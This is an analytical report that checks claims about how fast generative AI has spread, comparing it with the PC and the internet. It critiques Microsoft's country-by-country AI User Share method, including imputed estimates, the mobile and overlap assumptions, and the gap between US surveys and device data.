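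Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, made this objection in an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, a research centre at Columbia University. They argue that AI is a "normal technology" whose effects will take decades, as electricity's did. They write that the comparison with the PC leaves out both the hours people spend and the price they pay. They think AI may have spread much more slowly than the PC on some measures. Both contributed to the Report, Kapoor as a member of the writing group and Narayanan as a senior adviser.

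The economists' headline figures don't resolve the point about hours, and Bick, Blandin and colleagues describe current adoption as "widespread but shallow". But the claim that more people had started using AI than personal computers when each technology was the same age does not depend on hours. The Report's word "adopted" can mean either having started to use something or having come to rely on it, and there is good evidence only for the first.

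A smaller mismatch is that the government asked about computers "at home", while the economists ask about AI anywhere outside work, because people use it on their phones. A student who used a computer only in a college library in 1984 would have answered no to both the work and home questions. Closing the gap would take about one adult in five, and there can't have been that many such people.

### A free website against an expensive machine

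Someone who wanted a home computer in 1984 had to buy one, whereas ChatGPT is free to try and most people already had a device they could use it on.

Bick and colleagues think low cost is a likely reason for AI's fast spread outside work, and they warn that equal rates of use at work need not mean equal benefits. Their early data fit this explanation, since AI was far ahead of the PC at home, where people had to pay for their own PCs, and about level with it at work, where the employer usually paid. Even at work, though, people had to wait for their employer to buy a PC. Deming told the Harvard Gazette that many people use AI at work without their company having formally adopted it. A US Census Bureau survey found that only 5.4% of firms used generative AI in February 2024, far below the share of workers who said they did a few months later.

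The Report's claim about speed can be true even if the difference in cost explains the speed, but fast adoption of a free product is weak evidence that people value it highly. A person who types a question into a free website may only be curious, whereas a family that spent a large part of its savings on a computer in 1984 must have expected a lot from it.

Why AI spreads quickly matters less for the Report's purpose. Governments and workers have the same amount of time to adapt whether it spreads quickly because it is free or because it is useful.

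### Devices and networks already in place

In the same interview, Deming argued that generative AI also spread quickly because it built on the computers and internet access people already had, though he called this "informed speculation". By 2022, 96.8% of Americans aged 18 to 64 lived in a household with internet access, so almost all of them could use ChatGPT the day it launched. When the IBM PC launched in 1981, each one had to be manufactured, shipped and sold before anyone could use it.

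Epoch AI tries to allow for this by comparing AI with the pace expected of any technology that arrived in 2022. It estimates that pace from historical data on American households, covering technologies from electricity and the telephone to the microwave oven. Technologies that eventually reached 70% of households took about 40 years to do so around 1900, but about 17 years around 2000. Epoch thinks better infrastructure is at least part of the reason. If the trend continued, a technology launched in 2022 would take about 8 years to reach 10% of households and about 10.5 years to reach 30%.

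Epoch estimates that ChatGPT took just under two years to reach 10% of Americans as weekly users and about six more months to reach 30%. Six months looks too short. Epoch assumes that the US share of ChatGPT's users equals the US share of visits to its website, 15.7%. On that assumption, ChatGPT would have needed about 220 million weekly users worldwide to reach 10% of Americans and about 650 million to reach 30%. OpenAI's count was already 350 million in December 2024 and did not pass 650 million until the summer of 2025, so going from 10% to 30% must have taken longer. Even so, ChatGPT reached 30% in under three years, less than a third of the time the trend predicts.

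Epoch's analysis has other weaknesses. It compares individuals with households, and it includes only technologies that succeeded, mostly consumer electronics. A website may not be comparable to an appliance such as a dishwasher. However, Epoch notes that ChatGPT also reached 100 million users faster than Instagram, Spotify or Netflix, which needed no new hardware either. Existing infrastructure therefore explains part of AI's lead over the PC, but probably not all of it.

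### From the United States to the world

All the PC figures and the AI survey figures come from the United States. Testing the claim worldwide in the same way would require surveys of computer use in the early 1980s from many countries, and the economists' study contains none.

A rough calculation suggests that the worldwide claim is true anyway. OpenAI counted 700 million weekly ChatGPT users 32 months after launch, just under 9% of the world's population. In October 1984, 38 months after the IBM PC came out, the world had about 4.8 billion people, so the same share would have been more than 400 million computer users. Even if 50 million computers had been in use, a generous figure for a time when selling a million of one model was a record, each would have needed more than eight users to reach that share. Removing duplicate ChatGPT accounts would lower the AI figure, but not by nearly enough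 to change the result.

We can't infer much from this about any particular country, because ChatGPT was available in most countries from the beginning, while in many of them computers only became common in shops years after 1981. If we measured PC adoption in each country from when people there could first buy one, AI's lead would shrink in some places, but we can't tell by how much without old survey data.

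The comparison also depends on which country's PC adoption is used. In a country where fewer than 10% of people use AI three years after ChatGPT's launch, AI has probably spread faster than the PC did there, but more slowly than the PC did in the United States, where it had reached 20% at the same point. A minister in such a country who reads that AI has spread faster than the PC might think of American offices in the 1980s and overestimate how widely AI is used at home. The Report's Introduction is a better guide because it limits the claim to "some places".

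### The AI Index's 53%

The annual AI Index from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) makes the same comparison. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) lists among its main findings that generative AI reached a "population adoption" of 53% in its first three years, faster than both earlier technologies. The list does not specify which population this is.

The 53% figure is for the United States. The economics chapter of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* takes it from the website of Bick, Blandin and Deming's tracker. A note under the chart gives the same launch dates (1981, 1995 and 2022) and the same age range (18 to 64), and says the chart combines the surveys from each year. The tracker's four readings for 2025 average 52.6%, which rounds to 53%.

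Both 53% and 28.3% describe Americans in 2025, but the lower figure is an estimate that Microsoft produces by a different method. The wording in the list of main findings is confusing because the same passage gives adoption rates for individual countries, including 61% for Singapore and 28.3% for the United States. A reader would naturally take 53% as a figure for the world and conclude that Americans are far behind.

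Even Microsoft's figure would put AI ahead of the PC, which had reached 20% of American adults about as long after its introduction. AI would be roughly level with the internet, which was at 20% after two years and 60% after seven. If the internet's share grew evenly between those years, it was about 28% at year three.

The AI Index therefore adds no independent evidence for the Report's comparison with the PC, because it repeats a later result from the survey that Bengio and colleagues cite. The two publications also share a contributor, Nestor Maslej, who was a core writer of the Report and a member of the AI Index staff.

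## How adoption is estimated country by country

The survey behind the comparison with the personal computer covers only Americans, and few other countries have one like it. For national adoption rates, the Report relies on estimates from Microsoft, whose Windows system runs on most of the world's desktop computers. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses records these computers send to Microsoft to estimate AI User Share, the share of people aged 15 to 64 who use AI, in 147 economies (mostly countries, plus a few territories such as French Guiana). All five researchers work at Microsoft's AI for Good Lab.

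They start with the share of Windows users who use AI and scale it to the whole working-age population:

AI User Share = share of Microsoft users who use AI × share of people with a desktop device × mobile scaling factor

The full calculation also corrects for people who don't share their data and for people who use AI on both a computer and a phone. An imaginary country with 10 million working-age people shows how the steps fit together. Its inputs are made up because Misra and colleagues' paper gives each country's result but not its opt-in rate, device count or mobile ratio.

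### Who counts as an AI user

Windows telemetry shows whether someone has visited any of 19 AI products, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, DeepSeek and Microsoft's Copilot. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) points out that a single visit during the period counts as use. MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026) presents the measure as the number of people who use AI daily, which would be a much stricter test.

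Misra and colleagues leave out anyone with less than 90 minutes of recorded activity in a month, or about three minutes a day. This threshold covers all activity on the computer, not just AI use. They reason that people who rarely use their Windows computer may do most things on another device, where Microsoft can't see them using AI. Including them would pull the share down.

Suppose 1,000 people in the imaginary country share their data. Of these, 300 fall below the threshold, and 15 of them visited an AI site. Of the other 700, 280 visited one. The raw share is 280 ÷ 700 = 40%. Without the threshold, it would be 295 ÷ 1,000 = 29.5%.

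A later step applies this 40% to all active Windows devices, and Misra and colleagues do not mention a 90-minute threshold for that step. If the 300 light users use AI as rarely as their records suggest, the estimate for computers is more than a third too high, but 40% may be closer to the truth if many of them use AI on a Mac or a phone.

Gaps in the list of products, by contrast, lower the estimate. Someone who uses Meta's assistant only inside WhatsApp never visits a listed site, and neither does someone who only reads the AI summaries above Google's search results. The list also lacks Doubao, a popular Chinese chatbot from ByteDance. However, Copilot comes with Windows 11, and some people counted as users may have opened it by accident.

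### Countries where few people share data

Windows users can refuse to send diagnostic data. In many countries the majority agree, but in parts of Europe the vast majority refuse. Where the opt-in rate is below the global average, Misra and colleagues blend the country's raw share with the global average share:

weight = country's opt-in rate ÷ global average opt-in rate

adjusted share = raw share × weight + global average share × (1 − weight)

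If 20% of a country's users opt in, against a global average of 50%, its raw share gets a weight of 0.4. With a raw share of 40% and a global average share of 15%, the adjusted share is 40% × 0.4 + 15% × 0.6 = 25%. If the country's opt-in rate is above the global average, the researchers keep the raw share.

Blending prevents a few unusual users from producing an extreme result, but the weight doesn't depend on sample size. A large country where 20% opt in may still supply data from millions of computers, which makes random error tiny. The remaining worry is that people who opt in differ from those who refuse. Blending moves the country's estimate towards the global average without correcting for that difference. With the same weight, a raw share of 5% would become 11%.

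The country's regional average would probably be a better substitute than the world average. In the final results, 22% of working-age people in Europe and Central Asia use AI, compared with 15% worldwide, so blending in the world average has probably lowered the figures for European countries with low opt-in rates.

The adjustment can also make adoption appear to grow when it hasn't. If the global average rose from 15% to 20% and nothing changed in the imaginary country, its adjusted share would still rise from 25% to 28%.

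### From computers to people

The next step accounts for people who have no computer. Misra and colleagues estimate the total number of desktop computers and tablets by dividing the number of Windows devices active in a month by Windows' market share, which they take from the web analytics company StatCounter. They then divide that total by the working-age population. If the imaginary country has 2.8 million active Windows devices and Windows has 80% of the market, there are 3.5 million devices, or 0.35 per working-age person.

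Some rich countries have more than one device per person, so the researchers convert the ratio to a scale:

device scale = 0.1 + 0.9 × (country's ratio − lowest ratio) ÷ (90th-percentile ratio − lowest ratio)

Nine in ten countries have a ratio at or below the 90th-percentile ratio. If that ratio is 0.95 and the lowest is 0.05, the imaginary country's scale is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.30 ÷ 0.90 = 0.4. Multiplying the adjusted share of 25% by 0.4 gives a desktop share of 10%, the estimated share of people who use AI on a computer.

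The 0.1 at the start of the formula is a floor. It makes little difference to the imaginary country, whose scale is 0.40 instead of 0.35. But it doubles the estimate for the country with the fewest devices, which has a ratio of 0.05 and a scale of 0.10. If that country had only one device per 100 people, its scale would still be 0.10, ten times its ratio.

Misra and colleagues added the floor because they thought the estimates for such countries would otherwise be unrealistically low. That is reasonable, since several people may share a computer in a school or an internet café. But they give no measurement to support 0.1 rather than, say, 0.05, which would halve the desktop estimate for the country at the bottom. The floor also raises the phone estimate, which is a multiple of the desktop estimate. The lack of support for 0.1 is a particular problem for the Report's claim about countries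 below 10%.

At the other end, the scale treats devices as if they were people. Suppose half of a country's workers have two computers each, one at the office and one at home, and the other half have none. The ratio is 1.0, the same as if everyone had one. If only people with computers can use AI on them, the method makes the desktop share twice as high as it should be. (The researchers call the 90th percentile a cap, though the formula as printed would give a country with still more devices a scale above 1.)

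Microsoft's later reports also mention an adjustment for internet access. They cite the 2025 paper for the method, but its formulas have no term for internet access. Either the company has changed the calculation or it is describing the device adjustments loosely.

### Adding phones

Microsoft has little direct data on phones, so Misra and colleagues estimate phone use from web traffic. StatCounter publishes the ratio of mobile to desktop traffic in each country. The researchers multiply the desktop share by this ratio to get a mobile share:

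mobile share = desktop share × mobile factor

AI User Share = desktop share + mobile share − (desktop share × mobile share)

With a desktop share of 10% and a mobile factor of 1.2, the mobile share is 12%. The two add up to 22%. Subtracting the estimated overlap of 1.2% (10% × 12%) leaves an AI User Share of 20.8%, or 2.08 million people in the imaginary country.

The method assumes that people divide their AI use between phones and computers as they do the rest of their web use, which may not be true. Someone who reads the news on a phone may use AI mainly to write reports on a computer, in which case the mobile share is too high. Others may have no computer and use ChatGPT only on their phone. Traffic is also an unreliable measure of the number of users, because one person who opens many pages can generate more traffic than several who open a few. If the correct factor were half as large,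 the imaginary country's rate would be 15.4%; if it were twice as large, the rate would be 31.6%. Misra and colleagues acknowledge that their mobile assumptions "are difficult to validate".

When a country's mobile ratio is more than 1.8 times the regional average, the method replaces it with the regional average. This can make a country where people rely slightly more on phones appear to have far fewer AI users. Suppose a region's average ratio is 1.5 and two of its countries both have a desktop share of 10%. A country with a ratio of 2.7 keeps it and has an estimated adoption of 34.3%. A country with a ratio of 2.8 is given 1.5 instead and has an estimated adoption of 23.5%. The rule matters most where phones dominate, which is common in poorer countries.

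The estimate of the overlap is the weakest part of this step. Multiplying the two shares is correct only if they are statistically independent, so that people who use AI on a computer are no more likely than anyone else to use it on a phone. In the example, independence would mean that only 12% of people who use AI on a computer also use it on a phone. The real proportion must be higher, since someone with a ChatGPT account can install the app. The next table keeps the desktop share at 10% and the mobile share at 12%.

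| Desktop AI users who also use AI on a phone | Resulting AI User Share |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| 12% (independence) | 20.8% |
| 50% | 17% |
| 80% | 14% |
| All | 12% |

In a footnote, Misra and colleagues accept that the true overlap between desktop and phone users is probably larger than they assumed, and say this could make their totals slightly too high. The overestimate may be more than slight. If 80% of the desktop users also used AI on a phone, 20.8% would be almost 50% higher than the true figure.

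They also note that including phones does not change the trend they observe on desktops. This is a fair reason to use the measure to track one country over time, as long as people don't switch between desktops and phones. It gives less support to the Report's claims, which are about whether a country's adoption is above 50% or below 10%.

### Countries that share an estimate

A country gets its own estimate only if it has at least two million inhabitants and enough Windows traffic. Where possible, Misra and colleagues put the others into small regional groups, pool the data and give every country in the group the same result. These are imputed estimates. They account for 36 of the 147 economies, and 29 of the 36 are in sub-Saharan Africa. The identical figures in the country table show six groups:

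| Economies with the same imputed estimate | Number | AI User Share |
|---|---|---|
| Angola, Madagascar, Malawi, Mozambique | 4 | 8.91% |
| Nigeria, Ghana, Niger, Mali and others in West Africa | 12 | 8.71% |
| Venezuela, Guyana, Suriname, French Guiana | 4 | 8.34% |
| Cameroon, Chad, both Congos, Central African Republic | 5 | 7.04% |
| Ethiopia, Tanzania, Uganda, Sudan and others in East Africa | 8 | 6.37% |
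| Afghanistan, Tajikistan, Turkmenistan | 3 | 5.15% |

The adoption estimates are given to two decimal places, which implies far more precision than the data for these countries support. Nigeria and Niger both have 8.71%, although Nigeria's income per person is about two and a half times Niger's. When the researchers pool data, the country that supplies the most telemetry has the most influence on the result, so Niger's figure may largely reflect AI use in Nigeria.

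Combining an imputed estimate with a national statistic can produce misleading figures. The country table also gives AI users as a share of the connected population, meaning people with internet access. For Uganda this share is 66%, higher than in Singapore or the United Arab Emirates. It was calculated by dividing an East African average of 6.37% by Uganda's own internet access rate of just under 10%, so it is almost useless as a measure of AI use among Ugandans who are online. Misra and colleagues avoided this mistake in their main analysis of connected populations by using only the 111 economies with their own estimates.

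A country's figure can be unreliable even when it is the country's own estimate rather than an imputed one. The researchers warn that they have limited telemetry from Russia, Iran and parts of China, yet none of these three countries is marked as imputed. Some small countries are missing, including Iceland, Luxembourg and Estonia, which each have fewer than two million people, so we can't tell from this source whether adoption is above 50% in any of them.

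### Checks against other data

Misra and colleagues compared their ranking with several existing indices. Their top five countries all appear in the top 20 of indices such as the Oxford Government AI Readiness Index. This is weak support, because such indices mostly rate how well governments and industries are placed to develop or use AI. A country could have an excellent national strategy but few users. Even a perfect match in rank would not test the percentages, because the order would be the same if every estimate were twice the true figure.

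The researchers also looked at how often people search Google for "ChatGPT" and found exceptionally high interest in Sri Lanka, Peru, Nepal, Pakistan and Panama. They see this as support for the finding that computer users in many developing countries are keen on AI. But Sri Lanka's AI User Share is only 6.2%, or about 12% of its connected population, compared with an average of around 20% for connected populations. Either Sri Lankans search for ChatGPT without using it much or the estimate is too low.

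A World Bank study instead ranked countries by visits to ChatGPT per internet user. Brunei, Suriname and St Kitts and Nevis ranked highest. Misra and colleagues suggest that a few heavy users can distort visit counts in such small countries. Their own method has an advantage here because it counts each person once, however often they visit. The two rankings agree more closely on Singapore, the United States and Canada.

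Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) acknowledges that "no single metric is perfect, and this one is no exception", but calls the measure the strongest available for comparing countries. That may well be right, because a survey in 147 economies would be expensive and Microsoft can update its figures every quarter.

### The countries above 50%

The Report's "over 50% of the population" figure is based on two estimates, 59.4% for the United Arab Emirates and 58.6% for Singapore. Norway comes third at 45.3%, followed by Ireland at 41.7% and France at 40.9%. Misra and colleagues treat the top two as outliers, since most rich countries fall between 25% and 45%.

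People aged 15 to 64 would have to make up 84% of the UAE's population (50 ÷ 59.4) for working-age users alone to equal half of all residents. The UAE comes close because so many of its residents are foreign workers. Singapore would need 85% and is further off. Some teenagers and pensioners use AI too, so "over 50% of the population" could have been true of the UAE in 2025, but the source doesn't show it for either country.

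The assumption about overlap matters here as well. Misra and colleagues don't publish separate computer and phone shares for the UAE. If the two were equal, each would be about 36% to produce the total of 59.4%. The total would then fall below 50% if more than about 62% of those who used AI on a computer also used it on a phone. That much overlap is quite possible. The device scale could inflate the figures further, because both countries have many office workers who may have two computers and many migrant labourers who may have none.

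Other errors may have kept countries off the list. If Norwegians or the French share less data than average, blending has pulled their figures towards the world average, and their true rates could be higher. The figures for every country also exclude people who use AI only inside other apps.

The 2025 figures were also a little out of date when they appeared, because the researchers pooled data going back to late 2024. The effect is clearest for China, which is listed at 15.4% in the country table. According to another part of the same paper, its share had already reached 20% after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its chatbot in January 2025.

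Microsoft has since published three updates. Microsoft (2026) put adoption at 64.0% in the UAE and 60.9% in Singapore for the second half of 2025. By March 2026, those figures had risen to 70.1% and 63.4%, with Norway next at 48.6%. The latest update, published on 21 September 2026, covers the second quarter. It puts the UAE at 73.3% and Singapore at 64.3%, according to RYT9's *Microsoft เผยการใช้ Gen AI ทั่วโลกเพิ่มต่อเนื่อง* (2026).

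| Economy | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 59.4% | 64.0% | 70.1% | 73.3% |
| Singapore | 58.6% | 60.9% | 63.4% | 64.3% |
| Norway | 45.3% | 46.4% | 48.6% | close to 50% |
| Ireland | 41.7% | 44.6% | 48.4% | close to 50% |
| France | 40.9% | 44.0% | 47.8% | 49.6% |
| South Korea | 25.9% | 30.7% | 37.1% | 40.6% |
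| United States | 26.3% | 28.3% | 31.3% | 33.0% |
| World | 15.1% | 16.3% | 17.8% | 18.8% |

The second-quarter figures for South Korea and the United States come from 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), which also describes Ireland, France and Norway as close to 50%. Its figure of 70.1% for the UAE is from the first quarter. *La France vient de progresser sur le classement mondial de l’IA* (Rakt, 2026) puts France fourth with 49.6%, so the country in third place must have been between 49.6% and 50%, and still only two countries were above half. At the pace of the past year, Ireland and France would both pass 50% by the end of 2026. That would double the number of countries above 50% from two to four, even though the method's possible errors are too large for the difference between 49.6% and 50.4% to be meaningful.

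The switch from half-yearly to quarterly figures makes the growth harder to interpret. If one visit in the period is enough to count, a shorter period should include fewer occasional users, and adoption has grown faster than the table suggests. If Microsoft averages monthly figures, the switch makes little difference. Its reports define adoption as use "during the reported period", which is consistent with either method.

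The Report's claim is better supported for the UAE now than when the Report came out. If 73.3% of working-age people use AI, they make up more than half of all residents as long as people aged 15 to 64 are at least 68% of the population, which they certainly are in the UAE. The overlap between computer and phone users also matters less. Assuming equal shares on the two devices, the UAE's total would fall below 50% only if nearly everyone who used AI on a computer also used it on a phone. Singapore's total, at 64.3%, would fall below 50% if about three quarters of computer users also used AI on a phone.

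In news coverage of the new figures, the headline of البيان's *الإمارات تتصدر استخدام الذكاء الاصطناعي التوليدي عالمياً بنسبة 73.3 %* (2026) repeats the Report's slip about the population by giving the UAE's 73.3% without an age range. Another Emirati newspaper article, الاتحاد's *مايكروسوفت* (2026), specifies people aged 15 to 64.

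## Where adoption is below 10%

The Report says that adoption rates "likely remain below 10%" across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. The evidence is the same table that puts the UAE and Singapore above 50%, in which Misra and colleagues give estimates for 147 economies in the first half of 2025. In 59 of them, fewer than 10% of working-age people use AI. Of those 59, 55 are in the three regions the Report names, and the other four are Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Papua New Guinea.

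The claim that AI adoption is below 10% is right about most of Africa. In Asia, it is right about many countries, but they are home to a small share of the region's people. It describes Latin America poorly, whether one counts countries or people.

### Region by region

Misra and colleagues group Central Asia with Europe, and the Gulf states with North Africa. The count below is by continent, as in the Report, and includes Turkey and the Caucasus in Asia.

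| Region | Economies listed | Below 10% | Below 10% and imputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 41 | 33 | 29 |
| North Africa | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Asia | 40 | 15 | 3 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 24 | 7 | 4 |
| Rest of the world | 37 | 4 | 0 |

All 36 imputed estimates are below 10%. Among the 111 economies with their own estimates, only 23 are.

Only 12 countries in sub-Saharan Africa have their own adoption estimates, and eight of these are above 10%: South Africa (19.3%), Namibia, Botswana, Senegal, Gabon, Zambia, Côte d'Ivoire and the Gambia. The other four, Lesotho, Kenya, Zimbabwe and Rwanda, are below 10%. The finding that most of the region is below 10% therefore comes mainly from countries that Microsoft could not measure separately, including Nigeria, Ethiopia and the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

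Low figures for these countries are plausible, since a country that sends Microsoft little data probably has few computers. But the West African estimates give some reason to doubt them. The three countries there with their own estimates are all above 10%, while Nigeria, Ghana and ten others share a figure of 8.71%. Ghana has a higher income per person than Senegal and the Gambia, and the table implies that more of its people are online, yet its estimate is lower. The paper doesn't explain why Nigeria, with more than 200 million people, had too little data while the Gambia, with fewer than three million, had enough.

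The five North African countries are all above the line, but not by much. They run from 10.6% in Morocco to 12.7% in Libya.

Low adoption is common in Central Asia, South Asia and mainland South-East Asia. Cambodia has the lowest figure in the table, 4.6%. Laos, Sri Lanka, Bangladesh and Uzbekistan are between 5% and 7%, and Thailand, Iran and Pakistan are between 9% and 10%. Asia's three most populous countries, India (14.2%), China (15.4%) and Indonesia (11.7%), are all above 10%, as are Vietnam (21.2%), the Philippines and every Gulf state in the table. The table omits Yemen and North Korea, which would probably be below 10%.

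In Latin America and the Caribbean, 17 of the 24 economies are above 10%, including Brazil (15.6%), Mexico (16.7%) and Colombia (20.4%). The seven below are Cuba, Haiti, Nicaragua, Venezuela, Guyana, Suriname and French Guiana. Nicaragua's figure is 9.95%, which Microsoft later rounded to 10.0%. The last four share a single estimate of 8.34%, which probably reflects Venezuela because it has far more people than the other three combined. Guyana's actual adoption is very likely above 10%, since its income per person is higher than that of Chile, where adoption is 19.6%.

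Many countries are close enough to 10% that a modest error would move them across it. If the true rates were all a fifth lower than the estimates, 73 economies would be below 10%, compared with only 32 if they were all a fifth higher. Errors of this size are quite possible because the method accounts for phones only roughly.

### Countries, people or land

"Much of Asia" could mean many of its countries, many of its people or a large part of its territory. In South Asia, counting countries gives a very different result from counting people. Misra and colleagues give estimates for six countries there, shown below with rounded 2025 populations.

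| Country | Population | AI User Share |
|---|---|---|
| India | 1,460 million | 14.2% |
| Pakistan | 255 million | 9.7% |
| Bangladesh | 175 million | 6.5% |
| Afghanistan | 44 million | 5.2% |
| Nepal | 30 million | 12.3% |
| Sri Lanka | 23 million | 6.2% |

Four of the six are below 10%, and the simple average of the six rates is 9.0%. But that average gives Sri Lanka the same influence as India, which has more than 60 times as many people. A population-weighted average corrects for this:

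weighted average = sum of (population × adoption rate) ÷ total population

South Asia's population-weighted average adoption rate is about 12.6% (251 million ÷ 1,987 million), and weighting by working-age population gives almost the same result. Most of the region's countries are below 10%, but those four countries have only a quarter of its population. Without India, the weighted average is about 8%.

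Microsoft's figure for the world is also weighted by population, as Our World in Data notes.

The same exercise for the three regions in the Report's sentence gives these approximate shares:

| Region | Share of listed economies below 10% | Share of people living in them | Share of land |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 72% | 75% | 65% |
| Asia, without Russia | 38% | 17% | 20% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 29% | 9% | 8% |
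| All three together | 50% | 30% | 35% |

The claim that adoption is below 10% in "much of" the region holds for Africa on every measure. In Asia, adoption is below 10% in 15 of 40 countries, which might count as "much of" the continent, but those countries have only about one-sixth of its people, which hardly does. The claim doesn't hold for Latin America on any measure, because Brazil and Mexico have more than half of its people and both are well above 10%. If the sentence is read as a claim about the three regions together, it describes half of the countries but less than a third of the people.

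A shaded world map of these estimates could easily give the impression that most of Asia hardly uses AI, because Russia is below 10% too. Including Asian Russia, where few people live, raises the share of Asia's land below 10% from about 20% to more than 40%.

National averages also hide differences within countries. If half of Indians lived in states where 20% of people used AI and the other half in states where 8.4% did, the national figure would still be 14.2%, but another 730 million people in Asia would live in places below 10%. Misra and colleagues' table has no figures for states or provinces, so it can't show how many people live in such places.

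Whether India is below 10% also depends on who is counted. Bengio and colleagues refer to "the population" in the clause just before, so a reader may assume that the 10% is also a share of all inhabitants. About 68% of Indians are of working age, so if nobody younger or older used AI, Microsoft's estimate of 14.2% of working-age people would be only 9.7% of all Indians. On the same assumption, Indonesia would be at about 8%, and more than half of Asia's people would live in countries below 10%. But India would be back at 10% if just one in a hundred of its children and older people used AI. The loose wording therefore makes the claim easier to defend, but Microsoft's estimates are for working-age people, and on that basis India is clearly above 10%.

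### Lower-income economies

The body of the Report refers to lower-income economies rather than continents, which fits the table much better. Misra and colleagues also list income per person (GDP per capita) for 140 of the 147 economies, so adoption is easy to compare with income.

| Income per person | Economies | Below 10% | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $3,000 | 49 | 43 | 88% |
| $3,000 or more | 91 | 10 | 11% |

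The exceptions among the poorer countries are India, Nepal, Senegal, Zambia, Côte d'Ivoire and the Gambia. Exceptions among the richer ones include Russia, Thailand, Sri Lanka and Guyana. The pattern doesn't depend on the $3,000 line, which is arbitrary. Of the 60 economies under $4,500, roughly the World Bank's upper limit for lower-middle-income countries, 45 have adoption below 10%.

The income claim also depends less on imputation than the summary's list of continents does. Among countries with their own estimates, 14 of the 20 with incomes under $3,000 are below 10%, compared with 4 of the 12 in sub-Saharan Africa. Some of the link with income is built into the method, because poor countries have few computers. That would be a good reason to doubt the low figures in general, but not to prefer the list of continents.

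An official in Chile or Vietnam who reads only the summary may conclude that hardly anyone there uses AI, when about one in five working-age people do. The phrase "Many lower-income countries, especially in sub-Saharan Africa" would have been more accurate and just as short.

### Countries that have since crossed 10%

Microsoft published its next estimates in January 2026, after the Report's cut-off for evidence but a few weeks before the Report came out. They cover the second half of 2025 and put four more countries above 10%: Thailand, Iran and Nicaragua at 10.7%, and Pakistan, which has about 250 million people, at 10.3%. DeepSeek, a new and free Chinese chatbot, may have helped raise Iran's figure. Microsoft's *Global AI adoption in 2025* lists Iran among the countries where DeepSeek has been most popular, though Microsoft's data from Iran are thin.

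The first quarter of 2026 brought a larger change:

| Region | Economies listed | Below 10%, first half of 2025 | Below 10%, second half of 2025 | Below 10%, first quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 46 | 33 | 33 | 17 |
| Asia | 40 | 15 | 12 | 11 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 24 | 7 | 6 | 2 |
| Rest of the world | 37 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| World | 147 | 59 | 55 | 34 |

Myanmar's estimate rounds to 10.0%, so the unrounded figure could be on either side of the threshold. The other 20 economies that left the below-10% group all have imputed estimates, which take only three values. Angola, Madagascar, Malawi and Mozambique rose to 10.9%, Venezuela and the three economies grouped with it rose to 10.3%, and Nigeria, Ghana and the rest of the West African group rose to 10.1%. If the West African estimate had been 0.2 points lower, that group's 12 countries, with about 400 million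 people, would still be below 10%. This evidence is too weak to conclude that Niger or Sierra Leone has passed 10%.

Taken at face value, the new figures leave about 40% of Africans in countries where adoption is below 10%, compared with 75% in the first half of 2025. Most of the 17 African countries still below 10% are in the east and centre of the continent, including Ethiopia, Tanzania, Kenya and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Kenya's figure of 8.7% is especially disputed. *Kenya Records World's Highest AI Usage at 97.5%* (Whitehead, 2026) cites a survey which found that nearly all Kenyan adults who are online had used AI in the past month. In Asia, about 7% of people live in countries below 10%, the largest of which is Bangladesh. In Latin America and the Caribbean, only Haiti and Cuba are still below 10%, with about 3% of the region's people.

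Adoption is growing quickly in relative terms in some of the remaining countries. In Laos, the share of working-age people who use AI rose by 31% between June 2025 and March 2026, one of the fastest increases in Microsoft's data. But the share started at 6%, so it rose by less than two percentage points. The next table shows when several countries would reach 10% if each kept gaining percentage points at the pace of those nine months.

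| Country | June 2025 | March 2026 | Reaches 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic Republic of the Congo | 7.0% | 8.7% | October 2026 |
| Kenya | 7.8% | 8.7% | Spring 2027 |
| Bangladesh | 6.5% | 7.8% | Mid-2027 |
| Ethiopia | 6.4% | 7.6% | Autumn 2027 |
| Cambodia | 4.6% | 5.7% | Early 2029 |

These dates may be too early. The 2025 figures pool data going back to late 2024, so the gains took longer than nine months.

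Adoption rose in almost every economy in the second quarter of 2026, according to 凤凰网, and reached 16.2% in the Global South, Microsoft's term for the world's developing regions, up from 15.4% in the first quarter. Thailand, which had been below 10% a year earlier, was at 13.4%, RYT9 reports. If adoption in the countries just under 10% grew in proportion to the Global South as a whole, Lesotho would have passed 10% that quarter and Kyrgyzstan would have come just short of it.

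## Why surveys, device data and company data disagree

Two of the Report's sources give AI adoption rates for the United States, one almost twice the other. Bick and colleagues' survey found that 45% of adults used AI in late 2024 and 54.6% in August 2025. Misra and colleagues, who used Microsoft's device data from late 2024 to mid-2025, put the rate at 26.3%. By the survey's estimates, the US passed 50% in the second quarter of 2025 and belongs among the countries where over half of people use AI, but the rate based on Microsoft's data is only slightly more than half of that threshold.

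The gap has hardly changed since. The first two survey figures below are averages of quarterly readings.

| Period | US survey | Microsoft | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 to mid-2025 | 48.7% | 26.3% | 1.9 |
| Second half of 2025 | 55.2% | 28.3% | 2.0 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 57.9% | 31.3% | 1.8 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 61.8% | 33.0% | 1.9 |

Both sources show the US rate growing by about a quarter over this period. They disagree about the level, not the trend.

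### What could double the US figure

The time period can't explain the gap between the survey figures and Microsoft's. The main survey question sets no time limit, so it includes occasional users, but 36% of respondents in August 2024 and 38% in November had used AI in the previous week. Microsoft counts anyone who visited an AI product at least once in a much longer period, so its figure should be higher than a weekly one, but it is about ten points lower.

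Differences in which products are counted explain little more of the gap. In the survey, 15.8% of adults used AI built into other software, some of which Microsoft doesn't track. But 32.3% used ChatGPT, a larger share than Microsoft estimates for all 19 products it tracks, including ChatGPT.

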